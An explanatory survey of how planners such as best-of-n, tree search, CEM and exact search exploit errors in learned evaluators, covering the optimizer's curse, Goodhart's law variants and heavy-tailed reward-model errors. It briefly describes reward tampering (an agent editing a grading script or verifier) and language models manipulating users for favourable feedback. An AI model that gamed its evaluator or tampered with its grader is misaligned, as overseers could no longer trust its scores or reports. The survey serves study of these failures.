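# How the design of a planner affects how strongly it exploits errors in a learned evaluator

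## Planners, learned evaluators and how exploitation is measured

Many AI systems decide what to do by generating options, scoring them and acting on the one with the highest score. The procedure that generates and chooses the options is the planner. Designers usually cannot score every option by what they care about, because nobody can mark every draft a chatbot might write and a robot cannot try a thousand movements before making one. They therefore train a model, called a learned evaluator, to supply the scores, and it makes mistakes. A planner that searches for high scores finds good options as well as options the evaluator overrates. How many of each it finds depends on the evaluator's errors and on how the planner searches.

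A language model asked repeatedly to solve a school maths problem writes different solutions, some right and some wrong. The base distribution gives the probability of each solution before any selection. A reward model, which is a network trained to grade answers, gives each solution a number called its proxy score. The solution's true value is its worth by the real objective, which here is whether it is correct. If tidy, confident solutions were usually correct in the reward model's training data, a tidy, confident solution with a dropped minus sign may outscore a messy correct one. A candidate like this, with a proxy score far above its true value, is a fooling plan. The planner exploits the reward model's error if it samples such a solution and selects it for its score, even if the language model only made an ordinary mistake and did not target the error.

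Some errors of this kind are hard to avoid because the evaluator reduces everything that makes an answer good to a single number. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat this compression as the root of the problem, because a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score, and optimization then favours whichever is easier to produce.

### What the evaluator scores

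An outcome reward model grades a finished solution as a whole. Developers can train it as a classifier on solutions labeled by whether the final answer is right, or train it on pairs of solutions to give the preferred one a higher score. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that training on pairs constrains only the differences between scores. A score of 3 from such a model therefore means little without the scores of other answers for comparison.

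A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a partial solution, given the steps before it. To rank whole solutions, the planner must combine the step scores, usually by multiplying them, taking the lowest or using the last. The meaning of a step score is less settled. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish PRMs, which judge whether the current step is correct, from value functions, which predict whether a solution that continues from that step will reach the right answer. A common labelling method blurs this distinction by having a language model complete the solution from a given step several times (eight in Zhang and colleagues' experiments) and labelling the step by how many completions reach the right answer. A wrong step can then get a good label if the model recovers from the error. However,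 a planner choosing which unfinished solution to continue does need a prediction of how each will turn out. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) makes this case, arguing that a model built to verify finished solutions may fail to predict whether an unfinished one will reach the right answer.

In robotics the evaluator is often a world model combined with a cost. The world model predicts the outcome of a sequence of actions, and the cost measures how far that outcome is from the goal, so a low cost corresponds to a high score. Even with a correct cost formula, the evaluator can be wrong because the world model can mispredict the outcome. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, study planners of this type whose goal is an image and whose world model predicts image features. They use "adversarial" for a fooling plan, one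 that succeeds in the model's forecast but fails when the robot carries it out.

### The main planner designs

The simplest planner to describe is an argmax over all plans, which scores every possible plan and picks the one with the highest score. No language system can do this, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. In *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore write practical search as an argmax over only the lines of reasoning the algorithm reaches within its compute budget. The argmax over all plans is the limiting case.

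Best-of-n sampling draws n independent solutions from the base distribution, scores each and returns the one with the highest score. With n set to 16, for example, a language model attempts a maths problem 16 times and the planner selects the highest-scoring attempt. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which tests the method on school maths problems, describes it as particularly popular.

Beam search and tree search score partial solutions. Beam search extends several partial solutions by one step, keeps a fixed number of the best and permanently discards the rest. Monte Carlo tree search can return to a branch it had neglected. It moves down the tree toward steps that have scored well or that it has seldom tried, adds a new step, estimates where that step leads and uses the estimate to update the scores of the steps before it.

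When a plan is a list of numbers, such as motor commands, a planner can start with a rough plan and repeatedly revise it using the evaluator's predictions. The cross-entropy method (CEM) samples a batch of action sequences, keeps the few with the lowest predicted cost, and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to those. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) uses all the samples, giving more weight to those with lower predicted cost. Gradient planners calculate which small change to the actions would lower the predicted cost.

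Planning as inference samples from a reweighted distribution instead of picking the highest-scoring candidate. The planner multiplies each candidate's base probability by exp(score / temperature), then rescales the results to sum to one, an operation called exponential tilting. A high temperature leaves the base distribution almost unchanged, and a low one concentrates probability on the top scorers. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) note in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that exact tilting is infeasible for language models because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible continuation. Practical versions approximate it from a limited set of samples.

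### Misjudged plans and tampering

Writers on AI safety use "exploitation" for two different failures. In the maths case, the planner may submit a flawed solution that the reward model overrates. But if the language model has access to the computer that runs the grading script, it might edit the script to award full marks. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls the first failure reward gaming and the second reward tampering. Gaming takes advantage of a misspecified reward, including by crafting inputs that a reward model overrates, while tampering interferes with the process that computes the reward.

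Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction and analyse only tampering. One of their examples is a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, which a capable agent could use to set its own score. Language models with tools provide clearer examples, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) counts edits to a verifier, rewritten scoring scripts and writes to protected files.

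The design of a planner most directly affects misjudged plans, which are the subject here. The planner computes scores, some of them are wrong, and it chooses a bad plan before anything happens in the world. A sufficiently good evaluator would prevent this, but it would not stop an agent that can rewrite the grader, because such an agent can rewrite a good grader too.

The border is not always sharp. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studies language models that manipulate users into giving favourable feedback. The paper calls this "feedback gaming" because the models exploited flaws in the users' judgement and did not change what the users wanted, but it acknowledges that the mathematics would allow either description.

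### Measuring the damage

To measure exploitation, researchers need to know the true value of what the planner chose, even if only afterwards. In robotics, they can run the plan in a simulator. For maths problems, they can check the final answer, but this check is a proxy because language models can reach correct answers through faulty steps, as Zhang and colleagues found. Open-ended text has no such check, and human marking is expensive.

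Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by treating the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained the proxies, reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Later work has also kept the proxies smaller than the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. The method measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model but not how far the gold model departs from what people want, a limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

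Comparing gold and proxy scores shows how far the chosen output's true value falls below its proxy score. Some shortfall is normal even when the evaluator's errors are pure noise, because the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate, an effect called the optimizer's curse. The shortfall may also be harmless, since an output can be worth less than its score and still be better than the average attempt. Overoptimization is more serious, because further selection raises the proxy score but lowers the true value. Khalaf and colleagues use the term "hacking threshold" for the setting beyond which the true value declines.

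Tian and colleagues propose the adversarial rate, a measure for planners that revise a plan repeatedly. They execute the plan after every round of revision and record the problems that at least one version solves. The adversarial rate is the fraction of those problems that the final plan fails to solve, so it needs no reward scale.

The results also depend on how one averages over outputs. Most analyses use the expected true value, so one disastrous answer can outweigh many slight improvements. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the win rate, the proportion of head-to-head comparisons that the selected answer wins, which counts a disastrous loss the same as a narrow one. This changes the theoretical assessment of best-of-n, and some methods designed to improve on best-of-n are provably suboptimal when judged by win rate.

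### Measuring how hard the planner selects

The simplest measure of selection pressure is the number of candidates, which works well within one design. For example, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compares different reward models under best-of-n and treats equal n as equal pressure on each. The study draws 256 answers per prompt, ranks them by proxy score and calculates the probability that each would be selected if only n of the 256 had been drawn. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected true value for any smaller n without a new experiment.

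The density ratio is how many times more likely a planner is to return a given candidate than the base distribution is to produce it. It is more useful for comparing planner designs than the number of candidates, which indicates little about how much a planner can favor any particular output. For best-of-n, the ratio is at most n, because the planner can return a candidate only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. If a language model writes a particular plan that fools the evaluator once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-100 returns that plan at most 1% of the time, however high its score. Argmax over all plans has no such limit. If the same plan has the highest score, argmax returns it every time, which is a density ratio of 10,000.

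KL divergence condenses the density ratios into one number for the whole distribution. With p(y) for the base probability of an output y and q(y) for its probability under the planner,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)],

which is the average log density ratio over the planner's own outputs. It is zero if the planner has changed nothing. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculate it as log n − (n − 1)/n, an expression that *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives as an upper bound. It grows slowly: 1,000 candidates come to about 6 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural), and 60,000 to only about 10.

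Because KL divergence is an average, it can be small even when a planner makes one dangerous plan far more likely. For example, a planner might follow the base distribution 99 times in 100 and otherwise return one fooling plan whose base probability is one in a billion. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is about 0.15 nats, less than the 0.19 nats of best-of-2. But it makes the fooling plan about ten million times more likely, while best-of-2 can at most double the plan's probability.

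### Equal compute, equal KL and equal proxy score

Which planner exploits its evaluator more therefore depends on whether the comparison holds compute or proxy score equal, and both comparisons are valid. Suppose that two planners use the same reward model and that, as selection raises the proxy score, true value first rises and then falls along the same curve for both, but one planner moves along the curve twice as fast. Given the same compute, the faster planner may be past the peak while the other is still improving. If both are stopped at the same proxy score, they reach the same true value.

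An engineer with fixed hardware would naturally compare planners at equal compute, but the result depends on which compute is counted. In *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain that published gains often mix up the effects of language model size, evaluation compute, verification compute and hardware. They ask researchers to report the compute used for generation, evaluation and verification separately, along with elapsed time. The separation matters in the maths problem, where 64 ten-step solutions need 64 grades from an outcome reward model but 640 from an evaluator that the planner consults after every step.

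World-model planners raise the same difficulty. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), CEM and MPPI each run the model forward 9,000 times per decision, while a gradient planner makes 3,000 forward passes and 3,000 backward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, the budgets are equal. If it takes the same amount, the gradient planner uses a third less compute. Planners with the same number of rollouts can still search different sets of plans. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) compares two versions of CEM at 9,000 rollouts each, one of which searches only plans that hold each action constant for a whole step of the model.

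Equal KL is useful for limiting how far a system strays from its ordinary behaviour, but it has worked poorly as a basis for comparing designs. Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n, which chooses among finished outputs, with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model's weights to raise the score. Reinforcement learning used far more KL both to raise the gold score and to lower it, so it looked gentler at equal KL. But a model can move far from its starting point in ways that affect neither score, such as changes in phrasing, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. They conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between different algorithms. Many robot planners can't be compared this way at all. CEM draws its first batch from a generic bell curve, which doesn't represent ordinary behaviour, and a planner that returns one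 exact sequence of continuous actions has an infinite KL divergence from any smooth distribution.

Comparing planners at equal proxy score shows how much of an apparent improvement is real. On this basis, the two methods in the same experiments looked much more alike, though not identical. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, then reached a higher peak gold score. Of the three bases, this one best isolates the quality of what each planner finds, because the evaluator gives both results the same score. It works only when the planners share an evaluator, and it doesn't measure how far each would raise the proxy score if left to run. A planner that looks harmless at a moderate proxy score may go well past that score on its usual budget.

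## Why the highest-scoring option disappoints

The optimizer's curse arises even when the evaluator has no bias towards high or low scores. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates this with three options whose true values are all zero. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. Any single estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Someone who picks the top option and believes its estimate will expect 0.85 on average but get zero. This shortfall is proportional to the errors' standard deviation, so doubling the standard deviation would make it 1.70. The shortfall also grows with the number of options, from 0.56 with two to 1.54 with ten when the standard deviation is one.

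The highest estimate ranks first partly because its error happened to be favourable. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, derives this effect from the distribution of the maximum. The highest of n estimates falls below a given level only if all n do. If each estimate falls below that level with probability F, n independent estimates all fall below it with probability Fⁿ. In the example, a single estimate falls below 1 about 84% of the time, but the highest of ten falls below 1 only about 18% of the time.

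A closely related effect in economics is the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports that in the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. It also reports that in classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

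### The general inequality

The result does not depend on normal errors. Suppose that option i has true value vᵢ and score sᵢ, and that each score is unbiased, meaning that it averages vᵢ over the possible errors. Let w be the option with the highest score and b the option with the highest true value. Then, as Ben-Haim shows,

s_w − v_w ≥ s_w − v_b ≥ s_b − v_b.

The left-hand inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the right-hand one because no option has a higher score than w. The choice of b depends only on the true values, not on the errors, so s_b − v_b averages zero. The average disappointment, s_w − v_w, is therefore at least zero, and it is positive if another option ever outscores b. The proof does not require the errors to be independent or equal in size.

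The amount of disappointment depends on how the true values and errors are distributed. If the true values are equal and the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the expected disappointment is σ times the average maximum of n standard normal draws. *From Curiosity to Caution* uses the classical result that this average is at most √(2 log n) and approaches that bound as n grows, so the disappointment grows roughly as σ√(2 log n). The bound is somewhat high for realistic numbers of options. With 100 options, it is 3.03, while the actual average is 2.51. With 10,000 options, the actual average is 3.85, so multiplying the number of options by 100 adds only about 1.3σ to the disappointment.

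Differences in the options' true values reduce the expected disappointment, because the best option is then more likely to score highest. When three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the best option scores highest 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler originally reported a disappointment of 0.22 for this case, but published a correction (2007) after finding an error in their simulation.

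Disappointment is also smaller when the options share errors. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options, each as likely to be overrated as underrated by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one option is overrated 75% of the time, and the planner picks an overrated one. If the errors are identical, both options are overrated half the time and underrated half the time, so the average disappointment is zero. A hundred slight rewordings of one answer may therefore produce less disappointment than a hundred unrelated answers, because a reward model is likely to misjudge the rewordings in the same way.

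### Disappointment without harm

The highest-scoring option can disappoint even when the planner could not have chosen better. In the three-option example, every option was equally good, so the only mistake was believing the estimate. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies how to choose between treatments after a randomized experiment, distinguishes choosing a treatment from forecasting how well it will work. The forecast requires correcting the chosen treatment's estimate, but according to the paper, uncorrected estimates should work well for choosing the best treatment.

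Choosing the highest-scoring option can help and disappoint at once. Suppose the true values of a planner's 100 candidates follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, and the evaluator adds an independent error with the same distribution. The variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the top score averages 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.55. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each accounts for half of the top score. The winner's true value therefore averages about 1.77, which is well above the candidates' mean of zero but only half its score.

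Suppose a planner picks the highest-scoring of 100 candidates, and each score is the candidate's true value plus an error, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The top score averages about 3.55, but the winner's true value averages only half that, about 1.77. This is still better than a random candidate, which is worth zero on average, but worse than the 2.51 a perfect evaluator would find. With 10,000 candidates, the top score rises to about 5.45 and the winner's true value to about 2.72. The gap between them widens as the planner draws more candidates, but the true value keeps rising, so overoptimization never sets in.

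*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general form of this calculation, for systems in which language models propose changes and keep the one that measures best. Let h² be the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in value. A fraction h² of the winner's lead over the average candidate is then real, and the rest is overstatement. In the example h² is one half. If the errors had a standard deviation of 3, h² would be one tenth, and the best of 100 would score about 7.9 but be worth only 0.79, which is still better than a random pick. Gao and colleagues call this shrinkage from score to real value regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

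Even well-behaved errors can cause harm when the planner has no good options. The same paper considers a change that makes a system worse by an amount e, measured with a normally distributed error of standard deviation e. The change looks like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages about 1.53e, so the apparent gain averages about 0.53e, but accepting the change causes a loss of e.

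### Errors of unequal size

In the example with 100 candidates, a higher score always means a higher expected value. This can fail when the evaluator is more accurate on some options than others. Reward models, for example, are generally more accurate on answers similar to their training data.

*How much do you believe your results*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers 2,000 imaginary trials of health treatments whose true benefits follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Half the trials measure the benefit with an error of standard deviation 1, and the other half with an error of standard deviation 3. A treatment with a high result has, on average, a true benefit of half that result in the precise trials, but only a tenth of it in the noisy trials. The highest noisy result will be about 10, for a treatment with a true benefit of about 1. The highest precise result will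 be only about 4.6, but that treatment's true benefit is about 2.3. Choosing by raw score picks the noisy treatment, which is still better than picking at random but gives less than half the benefit of the best precise one.

If nobody knows which trials were noisy, a higher result can imply a smaller expected benefit than a lower one. By the essay's formula, the expected benefit rises to about 0.64 for a result of 2.5, then falls to about 0.52 for a result of 4.5. A precise trial is so unlikely to produce a result of 4.5 that the result probably came from a noisy one. The expected benefit recovers for still higher results because, even in a noisy trial, it is a tenth of the result, which is substantial when the result is very large.

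*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) describes a similar reversal, in which an extremely high performance can indicate less skill than a moderately high one because extreme outcomes depend more on luck. Denrell and Liu had analysed this reversal in 2012.

The size of an evaluator's errors can depend on an option's true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which true values are again normal with standard deviation one. The evaluator scores options perfectly if their true value is below −1 or above 1. To the scores of the mediocre options in between, it adds a normal error with standard deviation 2 that averages zero at every level of true value. An option that scores 1.5 is then worth about 0.9 on average, but one that scores 5 is worth only about 0.3. Options truly worth 5 are rarer than mediocre options whose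 errors raise their scores to 5, so most options at the top of the ranking are mediocre.

The average true value tends to 1 as the required score rises without limit, not to zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because a mediocre option worth nearly 1 needs the smallest error to reach a very high score. Their broader point still holds, since the gain from selection is bounded here even though the errors are unbiased and extreme errors are rare.

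### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. When a score is the sum of a true value and a normally distributed error, both usually contribute to a high score. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, a very high score usually comes from a single very large error, and the true value is close to ordinary.

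Denrell and colleagues simulated this with 50 firms, each of high or low skill, whose performance was their skill plus luck. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%. The proportion of high-skill firms kept rising when luck was normally distributed, but when luck followed a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution, the proportion first rose and then fell back towards its starting point of 50%.

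The same calculation applies to a planner that accepts only options above some score. Suppose half the options are good, worth 1, and the other half are worth 0. With standard normal errors, 76% of the options scoring above 1 are good, rising to 94% of those scoring above 3. With the t-distributed errors from the simulation, about 67% of the options scoring above 1 are good, but only 53% of those scoring above 10. Denrell and colleagues prove that the proportion returns to 50% as the threshold rises if and only if the errors are long-tailed, a subclass of heavy-tailed distributions.

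Their result depends on each firm's luck staying fixed. When the simulation drew new luck for each firm in every period, selection kept working even with the t-distribution, because a firm had to pass many independent tests. A fixed learned evaluator is closer to the fixed-luck case because it gives the same plan the same score each time, so scoring the plan again does not expose the error. A separate check might expose it if its errors are independent of the evaluator's.

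Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for numerical true values. Suppose the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail. As the score threshold rises, the average true value of the options above it then approaches the average for all options, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors are independent but their tails fall off fast enough, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the options above the threshold instead grows without limit.

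They also show that keeping the KL divergence small does not prevent the problem. For any fixed c, a planner can take the outputs that score above some very high level t and raise their combined probability to c/t. Each scores at least t, so together they add about c to the average proxy score. As t rises, the planner chooses these outputs less often, and under a heavy tail they are already common enough that the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The average proxy score can therefore be arbitrarily high while the planner's behaviour and its average true value hardly change.

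The evidence on whether reward models have heavy-tailed errors is limited. Kwa and colleagues used an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked approximately normal. Since random samples seldom reach the extremes, they also searched for token sequences with high scores. The best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary outputs. However, they could not search all sequences, and the scores are only indirect evidence about the errors.

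Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization, which light-tailed errors should not produce if they are independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true value. Answers may earn undeserved points through features that also make them worse, such as padding that a reward model scores as thoroughness.

### Kinds of Goodhart effect

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, where further selection is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) expands this into four outcomes, defined by what happens to true value as the required proxy score rises towards its limit.

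| Outcome | True value in the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Reaches its maximum, and the proxy score stays informative | Heavy-tailed true value, light-tailed independent error |
| Benign | Reaches its maximum, but the correlation between proxy score and true value among top options fades to zero | Normal true value, normal error of smaller variance |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed true value, heavy-tailed independent error |
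| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger for worse options |

These names describe only where true value ends up in the limit, not how it gets there. Catastrophic Goodhart counts as weak here because true value ends at its ordinary average rather than its minimum. But true value may first rise well above that average, and its later decline is then overoptimization in the sense used so far.

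Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong case in which true value cannot be negative and bad options tend to have larger errors. Selecting for high scores then selects for bad options, and true value falls towards zero. A lighter error tail makes this decline faster, the reverse of what happens with independent errors. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing how errors relate to true value, as well as how heavy their tail is.

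A high overall correlation between score and value does not always make it safe to choose the highest-scoring options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate how selective a planner can safely be if the errors have thick tails. At a correlation of 0.9, they advise against selecting anything narrower than the top 49% of options. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. A planner can be far more selective if the errors are normally distributed. At a correlation of 0.99, their rough formula then gives a limit of about one option in 50 billion, beyond which the score stops being informative. An ordinary accuracy test measures the correlation but may miss the rare errors that mostly determine how much selection is safe.

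### Shrinking the scores

The standard remedy for the optimizer's curse is to treat each score as evidence about true value. The decision maker states how true values are distributed before seeing any scores (the prior) and how errors arise (the error model). Bayes' rule then gives the expected true value for each score. In the example with 100 candidates, this halves every score, so the winner's 3.55 becomes 1.77. Smith and Winkler show that choosing by these adjusted values removes the expected disappointment if the prior and the error model are right, because each adjusted value is already the average true value given everything observed, including which option came first.

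Halving every score, however, leaves the ranking unchanged, so the planner makes the same choice with a more realistic forecast of its value. Shrinkage improves the choice only when it cuts some scores by a larger proportion than others, as in the health trials, where the noisy estimate falls from 10 to 1 and the precise one from 4.6 to 2.3. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) studies this situation when the error sizes are known. It cites earlier work that proved picking the largest estimate is suboptimal and suggested subtracting a multiple of each option's error size before comparing.

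*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on LessWrong, calls the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". Ben-Haim objects that it needs probability distributions that the decision maker may be unable to know. In the health trials, the expected benefit depends heavily on the assumed distribution of errors. If every trial has an error of standard deviation 1, a result of 10 implies an expected benefit of 5. If half the trials have an error of standard deviation 3, the same result implies a benefit of 1. The essay's last version allows errors of any size, with very large errors progressively less likely. No result can then imply a benefit above 0.57, and the expected benefit falls as results rise beyond about 2.8. These error models differ most at extreme scores, where the least data is available to decide between them and where a planner makes its choices.

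The prior can be wrong in the opposite direction. One reader of the essay pointed out that a heavy-tailed distribution fits the effects in more than 20,000 medical trials well. If effects follow such a distribution, very large results need little shrinkage, and a normal prior would shrink real breakthroughs too much.

Checking the highest-scoring option with a second model may not help if both models have the same error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which no policy produces any real gain, but a fitted model predicts a gain from the policy it recommends. A second model, fitted to separate data, predicts nearly the same gain because it is built on the same wrong assumption about how outcomes arise. Fresh data average out random errors but not errors from the form of the model.

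### A running example

A simple population of plans allows a direct comparison of the planner designs. The evaluator scores 999 in 1,000 plans correctly, and those scores follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The remaining 1 in 1,000 are fooling plans, each with a proxy score of 10 and a true value of −10. The base distribution draws from this population at random, so a planner that does not select among plans gets an average true value of −0.01.

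The evaluator looks good by ordinary standards. Proxy score and true value have a correlation of about 0.82 across the whole population. An engineer who tests the evaluator on 100 random plans has a 90% chance of seeing no fooling plan, and would then conclude that every score is exactly right.

Shrinking every score by the same factor would not help. Halving the scores leaves the fooling plans at 5, and a given correctly scored plan then has less than a one in 10²² chance of scoring that high. Someone who knew how the population was built could reject any plan that scores 10, but the planner has only the scores. If the candidates it compares include a fooling plan, choosing the highest score will almost certainly select it. Planner designs differ in how often they encounter fooling plans and in whether they always choose the highest-scoring candidate.

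## Argmax over all possible plans

An argmax over all plans picks the plan with the highest score, and this choice doesn't depend on the base distribution. If a plan that a language model would write once in a trillion attempts scores higher than one it writes almost every time, the argmax prefers the rare plan.

Suppose the running example contains one million plans, of which 1,000 are fooling plans with a proxy score of 10 and a true value of −10. The best correctly scored plan will score about 4.9, so argmax returns a fooling plan. It would still do so if engineers corrected 999 of the 1,000 errors, even though the correlation between proxy score and true value would rise from 0.82 to 0.9998. A larger space would help only if it contained correctly scored plans above 10 and no larger errors. Among 10²⁵ plans with normally distributed values, about 76 correctly scored plans would score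 above 10.

### Exact search in language models

It is impossible to score every possible text, but a program can sometimes find the highest-scoring one anyway. It can do this when the score is the probability that a language model gives the text. Each added word multiplies that probability by a number below one, so once a partial text is less probable than some complete text, the program can discard the partial text and all its continuations. In this case, the model's probability is the evaluator, and the quality of the text is the true value.

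Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used exact search to find the German translation that a neural translation system rated most probable for each of 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8% of them, it was an empty string. The table compares exact search with two ordinary methods, using BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation.

| Search method | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations | BLEU |
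|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (takes the likeliest next word) | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search with ten partial translations | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

The usual search methods worked because they failed to find the translation that the model scored highest. An earlier sign of the problem was that wider beams tended to produce translations that were too short. In an experiment in *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, BLEU peaks at a beam size of ten and then declines for this reason. A stronger model reduced the defect but did not remove it. The largest system that Stahlberg and Byrne tested still gave the highest score to the empty string for 25.8% of sentences.

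Forbidding empty translations did not stop exact search from choosing translations that were too short. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the highest-scoring ones were only 30% to 50% as long. Dividing each score by the translation's length, a common remedy, worked better. On the 48% of sentences used for this test, it raised exact search from 27.2 BLEU to 36.4, just below the 37.0 that beam search achieved without it. Exact search beat beam search, scoring 37.9, when Stahlberg and Byrne gave it the length of the human translation, which beam search did not have.

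The training data contained no empty translations, so the model had not copied the defect from it. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) attributes the defect partly to label smoothing, a training technique that makes a model less confident in each correct word. The probabilities of the words are multiplied together, so small losses of confidence add up over a sentence. If a model gives each of 40 correct words a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of about 1 in 7,500, so an empty string with a probability of 1 in 5,000 scores higher.

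Even a model without errors could have the same problem. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good possible abstracts. Suppose one training example in a trillion contains one of ten bad texts instead. A model that learned this distribution perfectly would give each bad text a probability of 10⁻¹³ and each good abstract only about 10⁻³⁰. Argmax would always return a bad text, while sampling would return one about once in a trillion draws.

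The same researchers ran exact search on 1,000 instructions with LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, and two versions of it trained to follow instructions, Alpaca and Guanaco. The most probable output was empty for 70.7% of the prompts with LLaMA-7B, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. This happened more often with open-ended prompts than with questions that have a single answer, as the researchers' argument predicts. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports that when empty outputs were blocked, 17.2% of LLaMA-7B's top outputs consisted only of "\end{code}", a formatting command. Narrower models were easier to fix. For a translation model and a story-writing model, Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable output of a given length was nearly always fluent, as long as the length was sufficient.

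Argmax also avoids some errors that sampling does not. In another example from the paper, a model writes 100-word stories and has a 10% chance of misspelling each word. A sampled story contains ten errors on average, and only about one in 38,000 contains none (the paper's figure of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is a mistake). The most probable story has no errors, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. Argmax is therefore robust to common errors that lower the score, but vulnerable to rare errors that score very highly.

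### Designs that fool a learned model

Exact search is also possible for small neural networks that score designs, such as recipes for concrete. In a common type of network, each unit outputs either zero or a positive sum of its inputs. A solver can treat each unit as an on-off switch and rule out combinations of settings until it proves that no other design scores higher. But the proof applies only to the network's scores. Wang, Lozano and colleagues (2021) warn in *Optimizing over an ensemble of neural networks* that such methods "may incorrectly prove the optimality of sub-optimal solutions", citing Smith and Winkler's paper on the optimizer's curse.

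One study compared single networks with averages of several networks on four mathematical functions with known optima. The two had similar errors on ordinary test data, but the designs that maximized the averaged score were generally closer in true value to the optimum, and varied less between repetitions, than those that maximized a single network's score.

Another approach limits where the solver can search. Zhu and Burer (2024), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, ran 37,800 experiments on seven functions with known values. They compared searching the whole box spanned by the training data with searching only designs whose inputs and predicted values were both blends of those already observed. With evenly spread training data, the restriction reduced the median gap between predicted and true value at the chosen design by 32% to 91% on six functions and slightly increased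 it on the seventh. The median distance between the chosen design and the true optimum fell less, by 7% to 30%.

Exact search is infeasible for larger design problems, so methods usually approximate argmax by changing a design step by step to raise its score, much as robot planners do with a world model. In *Design-Bench*, Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) collected tasks of this kind, including choosing DNA sequences, superconducting materials and the body shapes of simulated robots. Each task provides a fixed record of past designs and their measured values, and the method cannot test new designs before submitting its answer. They report that training a model on this record and then maximizing its predictions generally fails, because the search finds unfamiliar designs that "fool" the model.

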